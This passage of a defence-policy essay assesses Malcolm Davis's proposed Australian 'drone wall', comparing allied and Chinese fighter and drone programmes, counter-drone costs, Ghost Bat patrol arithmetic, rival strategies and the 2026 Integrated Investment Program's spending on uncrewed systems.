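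Wuthnow's finding that PLA analysts already assume the United States will intervene also supports Davis, because it means a clearer American promise to defend Taiwan would add little deterrence. Evidence that the intervention would succeed might still deter them, and Davis is right to worry about whether the forces can get there. Wuthnow, however, recommends making American targets less vulnerable and exploiting the PLA's need to crowd its forces into the strait without assured control of the air or sea. Much of that can start before any new aircraft is ready.

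### Fighters for the 2030s

Davis thinks the United States and its allies neglected long-range air defence for decades and are only slowly recovering. He writes that the American F-47 fighter could enter service as late as 2029 and that a joint British, Japanese and Italian fighter is not due until 2035.

The F-47 date was too early. In the same month as Davis's article, the US Air Force moved the planned *first flight* from January 2029 to 2028, according to Defense One's *F-47’s first flight expected in 2028* (2025). That target still stood in October 2026, with production aircraft due in service in the early 2030s, according to a Chinese news report, 环球网's *美国空军：六代机F-47首飞目标仍锁定2028年* (2026). Boeing, which builds the F-47, has since won the contract for the US Navy's next fighter as well. Altman and Rogoway report in *Industrial Base Concerns Over Building F/A-XX And F-47 Remain* (2026)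 that General Dale White, a senior Pentagon procurement officer, is concerned about Boeing building both at once.

Range will remain a problem even then. The Air Force plans a combat radius of more than 1,850 kilometres for the F-47, over 70 per cent greater than the F-22's but well short of the distance from Guam to the Chinese mainland. The fighters would still need tankers, which are easy targets for long-range missiles.

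So the allied gap is wider than Davis wrote. It is harder to measure against Chinese progress, because Davis compares the service dates of Western fighters with the first sightings of Chinese prototypes. The GJ-11 took six years to get from its first parade to service. If the GJ-X took as long from its discovery in 2025, it would enter service in about 2031, at roughly the same time as the F-47. One precedent is weak evidence for a forecast, but it shows that years can pass between an aircraft's first public appearance and its entry into service. Davis suggests that China may avoid the delays usual in Western projects, yet the same article reports that China's crewed H-20 bomber may not appear until the next decade.

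Davis's remedy is large numbers of low-cost collaborative combat aircraft with long range, heavy payloads and high performance. They would fight what he calls a "drone-versus-drone defensive air battle". Inside Unmanned Systems similarly argues that extra drones would spread sensors over a wider area and draw attacks away from crewed aircraft. The US Air Force said in July 2026 that its first such programme was on time, according to Air Data News' *US Air Force says F-47, B-21 and CCA programs remain on schedule*, so the schedule looks better than for the new fighters. But Davis wants aircraft that combine high performance with low cost, and he admits that producing them quickly will be very hard.

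### Factories, swarms and jammers

China would have a large advantage in a contest of numbers. It installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, nine times as many as the United States, and it makes at least 90 per cent of the permanent magnets that drone motors need, according to *The Next China Shock Will Hit Defence*, Andreas Urbanski's guest commentary for the British think tank RUSI. By mid-2026, a Pentagon drone initiative had received fewer than 3,000 of the 22,320 systems it had ordered. China's exhibits at Zhuhai included two new low-cost drones intended for mass production, according to *China’s CH drone family showcases new frontiers at Airshow China 2026* (Deng, 2026).

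Most cheap drones cannot fly far, though. The C-100, a small quadcopter bought by the Pentagon, has a range of just over ten kilometres, while the Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. Chinese forces would have to carry similar drones across by ship or aircraft. China's factories would therefore help it more on and around Taiwan than at the distances Davis's article discusses.

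Taiwan also hopes to defend itself with small, cheap weapons. Sheu Jyh-shyang, a scholar at a think tank funded by Taiwan's military, believes China meant many of the parade weapons to counter them, according to Focus Taiwan's *China parade weapons aim to counter Taiwan asymmetric warfare* (2025). Drones that direct artillery have stopped large armoured attacks in Ukraine, but ISW's *China-Taiwan Update, September 1, 2026* (2026) concludes that drone-directed artillery will probably not be enough to stop the PLA on Taiwan. If so, Taiwan would still need outside help, and any delay would harm its defence.

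Both sides' swarms would face defences. The Belfer Center reports that jamming and false satellite-navigation signals have made drones less effective in Ukraine since late summer 2024. China also has anti-aircraft guns, lasers and high-power microwaves to use against American drones. The allies have jammers too, but many of their interceptors are scarce and expensive. Urbanski writes that the United States used about half its Patriot missiles in the war with Iran and will need four to five years to replace them.

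Jamming gives both sides a reason to build weapons that need no link to a human operator. The Belfer Center judged that fully autonomous weapons suitable for defending Taiwan were at least five years away. Its timeline of events ends in December 2024, and AI has improved enormously since then. The estimate may therefore be too cautious now, although better models alone do not make batteries last longer.

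### An arms race on China's terms

The Belfer Center report examines Replicator, the Pentagon's programme, announced in August 2023, to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems. It warns that China would probably respond by building more autonomous weapons and more defences against them. The resulting race could favour Beijing, which has more industrial capacity, lower costs and, according to the report, less regard for international law. For example, if the allies spent a billion dollars on 100 combat drones and China spent the same on 200 because each cost half as much, the allies would fall a further 100 drones behind.

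This is a serious problem for Davis's remedy, because the ratio matters most when drones fight drones. It is less of a problem for weapons aimed at an invasion fleet, because the defenders need to sink enough ships to make the landing fail, not match China's number of drones. Allied restraint would not obviously prevent a race, since China displayed the GJ-11 four years before Replicator. The Belfer Center itself concludes that fully autonomous weapons are necessary for the American defence of Taiwan, despite the risk.

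It also considers a blockade China's most likely strategy, while Davis's article deals only with an invasion. In a blockade, American leaders would probably not let machines decide when to open fire on a coast guard ship. They might accept drones under human supervision to escort tankers and early-warning aircraft, a job that Davis's collaborative combat aircraft could do even if outnumbered.

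## What Davis wants Australia and its allies to build

Australia's navy has three Hobart-class air-defence destroyers, so losing one would remove a third of the class. The first of the new frigates is not due until 2029. In *Aligning for advantage*, Davis blames the ADF's lack of mass on decades of buying complex crewed platforms. He looks to uncrewed systems for the numbers that a strategy of denial needs, because more crewed platforms would cost too much and need people Australia doesn't have.

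The report makes six recommendations. The Department of Defence should buy many cheap systems alongside a few advanced ones, and replace its ageing policy papers on autonomy, some from 2020, with a single joint concept. It should build an industry that upgrades equipment continuously, and concentrate technology cooperation with Britain and the United States on fewer projects. It should spend more on defences against drones. Finally, it should use autonomous systems ambitiously, and Davis offers the drone wall as an example.

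### Cheap, numerous and soon out of date

Davis supports the Ghost Bat and the Ghost Shark, but fears that the ADF will buy them as it buys crewed aircraft and submarines, in small numbers and at high prices. He admires how quickly the Ghost Shark was developed. Work began in 2022, and the first prototype arrived in April 2024, a year early. The government signed a A$1.7 billion production contract in 2025. The army has experimented widely, for instance with small attack drones that can fly 20 kilometres, but Davis saw no sign that it was bringing such systems into service in large numbers.

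Davis's model is Brave1, a Ukrainian government hub that gives drone developers money, expertise and a chance to test their products in combat. Military units choose drones and jamming equipment from an online marketplace that Davis compares to Amazon. The developers learn what failed and send back a better version, sometimes within weeks. Australia has its own accelerator, the Advanced Strategic Capabilities Accelerator (ASCA), but Davis thinks it favours mature technology and should accept more failures. ASCA is quick for a defence ministry but very slow by Ukrainian standards. Its main projects typically run for up to three years, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *2026 Integrated Investment Program* (2026), the government's ten-year spending plan.

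Copying Brave1 in peacetime would be difficult. Ukrainian units find out every day which drones still work against Russian jamming, while Australian units would have to rely on exercises. Ukraine also uses up its old drones. If Australia bought 10,000 drones in 2027 and the design was obsolete by 2029, they would still be in storage. New software could keep some useful, but factories that can switch designs quickly may be more useful than a large stockpile. Davis partly recognises this. He wants shorter service lives and a larger defence industry, which he calls "highly challenging".

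Davis also wants AUKUS Pillar Two to concentrate on autonomy, long-range strike, and air and missile defence. Pillar Two is the part of the security partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States that develops advanced technology, and he fears that too many priorities will keep it from producing anything in time. Stephen Lovegrove, the British prime minister's adviser on AUKUS, has also said that it has too many priorities.

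Governments have not followed this advice. The 2026 programme still lists six areas: undersea warfare, hypersonic weapons, AI and autonomy, electronic warfare, quantum technologies and cyber. Cutting the list would have drawbacks. The three countries already use AI in operations to process data from sonobuoys, the floating sensors that listen for submarines. This is one of Pillar Two's clearest successes, but it does not fit neatly into any of Davis's three areas. Neither does electronic warfare, which he considers essential to a drone wall.

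### A dollar a shot

Davis worries that northern Australia could face a drone attack like Operation Spider's Web, in which Ukraine hit Russian strategic bombers in June 2025. The targets could include air bases, fuel depots and the Jindalee radar network, which monitors Australia's northern approaches. Expensive missiles are poorly suited to stopping a large swarm, so he wants more jamming, lasers and high-power microwaves.

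Davis quotes prices from Andreas Schwer, the head of EOS Australia. Schwer says that shooting down a drone costs $500,000 to $1 million with a missile and $15,000 to $25,000 with a rocket, while a cannon round costs about $150 and a laser shot $1. EOS sells laser weapons, so Schwer has an interest in the comparison.

The comparison is also uneven because a gun may need a hundred rounds to hit a small drone, which would raise the cost of a kill to $15,000. The dollar for a laser shot can cover little more than the electricity. If a laser system cost $20 million and destroyed 100 drones in its lifetime, the equipment would add $200,000 to the cost of each kill. Lasers become cheap per kill when they are used often, but cloud or sea haze can weaken the beam.

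Ukraine relies on another method, in which a pilot flies a small interceptor drone into the attacker. Its Sting interceptor costs US$2,100, according to The Strategist's *To beat cheap drones, Australia must make cheap interceptors* (2026). The targets are often Shahed-type drones, which cost up to US$50,000. In the war with Iran, American forces sometimes fired PAC-3 missiles costing US$3.7 million at such drones, at least 74 times the price of the target. The article proposes that Australia make at least 10,000 interceptors similar to the Sting for perhaps A$100 million. That is about A$10,000 each, more than three times the Ukrainian price, which leaves some room for Australian wages.

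These interceptors look like a better first purchase than lasers because they already work in large numbers. But each one protects only a small area and needs a trained pilot nearby, and northern Australia has many sites far apart. Price ratios also leave out the value of the drone's target. Firing a US$3.7 million missile to save an irreplaceable radar is worthwhile, as long as there are missiles left for the next attack.

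### Flying the drone wall

In a November 2025 article for The Strategist, Davis proposes a version of Ukraine's drone wall that would cover whole seas. Ukraine's is a strip 10 to 15 kilometres deep, where armed drones hunt Russian soldiers. In Davis's version, Ghost Bats would form the outer layer, using sensors, air-to-air missiles and jamming against incoming aircraft, missiles and drones. Behind them, a larger number of cheap uncrewed aircraft over the Arafura and Timor seas would intercept whatever got through. Crewed fighters and E-7A radar aircraft would manage the battle from the inner layer and serve as the last airborne defence. Missile batteries and counter-drone weapons would guard important sites on the ground.

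The Ghost Bat's ferry range, the distance it can fly one way, is about 3,700 kilometres. If it has to return, it can fly out at most half that distance, 1,850 kilometres, with no fuel left to patrol or fight. Davis suggests that the combat radius may be only a third of the ferry range, so he assumes between 1,200 and 1,850 kilometres. RNZ gave the outer layer a reach of 2,800 kilometres from the coast, which would require refuelling in the air or a one-way flight.

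A Ghost Bat patrolling 1,200 kilometres from its base at a steady 800 kilometres an hour would use 2,400 kilometres of its range flying out and back. That would leave 1,300 kilometres for the patrol, or a little over an hour and a half. Keeping one aircraft on patrol around the clock would therefore require about three in the air at any time. Davis imagines Ghost Bats flying from the Tindal air base to the Molucca and Bismarck seas, which are at least 1,600 kilometres away. At that distance, each would have less than 40 minutes on patrol, and seven or eight would need to be in the air. These figures are generous because they ignore fuel reserves and the weight of weapons.

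Davis gives a proposed price of US$8 million to US$10 million for a Ghost Bat and about US$88 million for an F-35, so one F-35 costs as much as nine to eleven Ghost Bats. By the arithmetic above, that many Ghost Bats could keep about three on patrol at 1,200 kilometres but only one at 1,600, even if none ever needed repairs. A single F-35 could not maintain a continuous patrol, so the Ghost Bats still provide more patrol coverage for the same money, but their advantage is much smaller than the difference in price.

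Purchase price also leaves out weapons, maintenance, data links, ground crews and the aircraft that direct the drones. In one 2025 trial, an operator aboard an E-7A controlled two Ghost Bats. Davis suggests using uncrewed MQ-25 tankers to extend their range, but gives no price for them. Some omissions favour the F-35, since maintaining F-35s for decades costs billions. But if the air force replaced each Ghost Bat after ten years and kept the F-35 for thirty, the purchase ratio would fall to three or four for one. Combat losses would reduce it further, and Davis says the Ghost Bat "can't really be considered expendable".

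The middle layer is the weakest part of the design. Davis calls it the mainstay of the wall, but names no combat aircraft for it and gives no numbers or prices. The aircraft would have to fly hundreds of kilometres over water, find a fast target and shoot it down, yet be cheap enough to lose. Nobody can say what the wall would cost until such an aircraft has been built.

### Missiles, submarines and cut cables

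*Understanding the Chinese military threat to Australia*, a 2026 Lowy Institute study by Sam Roggeveen and David Vallance, examines which Chinese weapons could reach Australia, but not whether China would use them. The drone wall is well suited to countering some of these weapons. A Type 055 destroyer might carry two or three dozen CJ-10 cruise missiles, which fly more than 1,500 kilometres, so it could fire at Darwin from roughly the distance at which Ghost Bats would patrol. The Ghost Bats might find the ship before it fired, and the cheaper drones behind them would have a chance of intercepting the missiles, which are subsonic. The wall would also be useful against Shahed-type drones launched from ships or a forward base.

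Faster missiles are much harder to defend against. Roggeveen and Vallance expect hypersonic weapons to supplement or replace the CJ-10 over the next decade. They also forecast that China could have more than 1,000 intermediate-range ballistic missiles by 2035, up from almost none in 2016. Davis accepts that drones may be unable to stop ballistic missiles or the faster cruise missiles, and would rely on ground-based interceptors for these.

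Bombers are a limited threat for now because China's H-6 would have to fly from artificial islands in the South China Sea or refuel on the way to reach Australia. Roggeveen and Vallance think a large stealth drone, apparently the GJ-X, could reach anywhere in Australia if it enters service. Davis designed the outer layer for this kind of target, but the drone's stealth would make it hard for a Ghost Bat's sensors to find.

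Davis would add two underwater vessels, the Ghost Shark and the smaller Speartooth, which has a range of 2,000 kilometres. They could help against Chinese submarines, each of which might carry 12 to 18 land-attack missiles. Davis calls arming such vessels a key step, and the 2026 programme lists strike as one of the tasks for both.

The Lowy study considers other threats more immediate. China can already attack shipping in the straits of the Indonesian archipelago, cut undersea cables and break into the computer networks that run Australian infrastructure. Its anti-ship ballistic missiles can reach the Timor and Arafura seas from the South China Sea. Davis's middle layer would fly over those seas but could not stop the missiles. Uncrewed boats could watch the sea lanes and cables, but a wall of aircraft would do little to protect either. The drone wall is a plausible defence against part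 of an attack on the north, but Australia would still need most of its other defences.

### Making an attack cost too much

In *Pickets, Pouncers, and Protectors*, a study for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, Clark and Byrd doubt that Australia can deny a great power anything for long. If Australia bought enough fighters and tankers to stop bombers, it would have less money to stop submarines, and the attacker would use submarines. They propose cost imposition instead, which means threatening losses or delays that the attacker would find unacceptable.

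Their design, developed in tabletop exercises, also has three parts. Uncrewed *pickets* far from the coast detect and respond to threats. Crewed and uncrewed *pouncers* delay or stop the attackers. Crewed *protectors* reinforce the pouncers or defend cities and bases. Real and decoy air defences at sea around Indonesia might make a bomber raid look too risky, even if some bombers could get through. Clark and Byrd would pay for this by redistributing A$12.8 billion already earmarked for uncrewed systems. They would add tankers and ground-based short-range air defences, and cancel a planned class of large warships that can sail without a crew.

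The forces resemble Davis's, but the standard of success is lower. Clark and Byrd treat denial as all or nothing, which is too strict, because probable failure can deter an attacker as well as certain failure can. They are more convincing on the practical point that a defence that stops half the missiles, though it doesn't deny the attack, forces the attacker to fire twice as many to get the same number through.

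Cost imposition also has a weakness, because Australia must guess how much loss Beijing would accept. Clark and Byrd think the threshold is fairly low because Australia is not a core Chinese interest. That is reasonable for a campaign to coerce Canberra over trade, but much less convincing for a war over Taiwan, when American bombers and tankers might be flying from Australian bases and China would have strong reasons to hit them.

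### Train the pilots first

Keirin Joyce, an Australian air force officer and former ASPI analyst, thinks armed forces are expecting too much of autonomy too soon. In The Strategist's *ADF must master the fight tonight before betting on tomorrow’s autonomy* (2026), he writes that research behind the small drones that pilots in Ukraine fly through video goggles peaked between 2011 and 2015, about a decade before the drones became effective weapons on a large scale. Autonomous drone racing had its comparable breakthrough only in 2023. Commercial users adopted the earlier technology within three or four years, so Joyce expects reliable autonomous attack on a simple battlefield between 2026 and 2028 at the earliest.

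Joyce also distrusts reports that AI-guided drones hit 80 to 100 per cent of their targets. Joyce thinks many of these drones are improvised systems in which a small computer imitates a pilot's thumb movements to keep the target centred in the picture. They wobble, lose the target in cluttered surroundings and are often less accurate than a skilled pilot. Joyce would therefore train many more pilots now, and collect the data and build the simulators that autonomous drones will need later.

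A single earlier technology is weak evidence for a timetable. The leading Zurich researcher Joyce cites says battlefield autonomy is decades away, which looks too pessimistic given how fast AI has advanced since 2023. Joyce's order of priorities is still sensible for defending bases, where pilots could fly Sting-type interceptors within a year or two. It is less useful over the Timor Sea, where the nearest pilot is hundreds of kilometres away and jamming can break the link to the interceptor. Relying on pilots also takes more people, and Davis turned to autonomy partly because the ADF is short of them.

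The Ghost Bat may offer a compromise. In *Fight Tonight, Prepare for Tomorrow*, Laird (2026) argues that the ADF can use it for surveillance now and learn from that before trusting it with more. According to the Royal Australian Air Force's *Beyond the Buzzwords*, a human mission commander still directs the team, and the aircraft cannot make lethal decisions by itself.

### Fast weapons and slow decisions

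Davis wants the ADF to adopt autonomous systems faster while still meeting its legal and ethical obligations, which he calls unavoidable. A person might only "start the loop" by giving a system its task, then supervise it. He doesn't explain how the ADF could meet its legal obligations faster, or name a project that the rules have delayed. The Ghost Shark prototype, which was subject to the same rules, arrived early.

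Turillazzi (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Australian Defence Forces*, has the opposite worry, that Australian strategies are too willing to remove people to gain speed. Turillazzi, a doctoral researcher at the Australian National University, supports the build-up and thinks AI could calm a crisis by identifying ships correctly and preventing false alarms. But in a crisis over Taiwan, warnings could spread through allied networks before anyone understood what was happening. Leaders might then raise their forces' readiness, and China might do the same. Tired operators might also approve whatever the software recommends, a habit known as automation bias.

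Another danger is that a Chinese commander who detects a Ghost Shark cannot easily tell whether it is hunting ordinary submarines or the ones that carry China's nuclear missiles. If the commander assumes the latter, a defensive patrol could look like preparation for nuclear war.

The Strategist's *The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it* (2026), a shorter version of the argument, proposes points at which software must wait for human review, records that allow auditors to check important decisions, and a public statement of what Australia will not automate. Turillazzi partly bases the case for human judgement on Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to review whether new weapons are lawful. The Australian government says it conducts these reviews. The need for judgement about each attack, however, comes from other rules, such as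 the ban on disproportionate harm to civilians.

Davis and Turillazzi disagree less than they seem to, because they mostly have different decisions in mind. A compulsory pause could waste the minutes a drone has to chase a cruise missile over the Timor Sea, while a cabinet deciding whether to put forces on alert can usually wait an hour. But Davis also wants the wall to be able to switch rapidly from defence to attacking ships and forward bases, and a human pause would be most valuable at that switch. He told RNZ that the wall would deter China, not provoke it, and that nobody was proposing to sink Chinese ships in peacetime. To a Chinese ship's crew, though, the defensive and attacking versions of the wall would look the same.

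### What the government is paying for

The 2026 programme sets aside A$12 billion to A$15 billion for autonomous and uncrewed systems over ten years. That is less than the A$16.4 billion to A$21.4 billion Davis counted in the 2024 programme, but the government probably hasn't cut spending. Davis appears to have added up whole budget lines, some of which also pay for other things. For example, the 2026 line for undersea warfare and uncrewed maritime systems is worth up to A$5.8 billion, but a factsheet from the Australian Department of Defence counts no more than A$4.5 billion of maritime spending as autonomous or uncrewed. According to the factsheet, the A$12–15 billion is a total of money spread across other categories, not a dedicated line as The Strategist's article on governing AI claims.

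The government's figures are a better comparison. In December 2025, the Australian Department of Defence's *Funding boost for Australian-made Ghost Bat* (2025) put the government's planned drone spending at "more than $10 billion" over a decade. Open Forum's *Send in the drones* reports an increase of A$2 billion to A$5 billion since the 2024 strategy, which matches the government's figures. However, the two programmes cover different decades, and inflation may account for part of the increase.

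Approved funding may matter more than planned funding. Davis found that the government had approved only A$640 million of his 2024 total. In 2026, about A$2.9 billion is approved for uncrewed aircraft, undersea and uncrewed maritime systems, and the army's uncrewed systems. The categories may not match exactly, but the difference is large enough to suggest progress.

Davis got much of what he wanted on counter-drone defence. The government plans to spend up to A$7 billion on it, more than double the earlier plan, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Albanese Government to invest up to $7 billion in counter drone defence* (2026). Lasers and similar weapons remain a longer-term investment. At sea, the government is buying Speartooths as well as Ghost Sharks. It will also expand its fleet of Bluebottles, uncrewed surveillance boats that run on sun, wind and waves, to 55, compared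 with the 15 Davis had counted in use.

Davis got less of what he wanted on cheap systems built in large numbers. Smaller uncrewed systems receive A$2.2 billion to A$3.1 billion, about a fifth of the uncrewed total, and all uncrewed systems receive about 3 per cent of the A$425 billion programme. Nuclear-powered submarines and their infrastructure receive A$71 billion to A$96 billion. The programme describes its uncrewed aircraft as "low-cost, expendable", but the only one it names under that heading is the Ghost Bat. The government has so far promised only to explore options for the cheaper aircraft that would fill the middle of Davis's wall.
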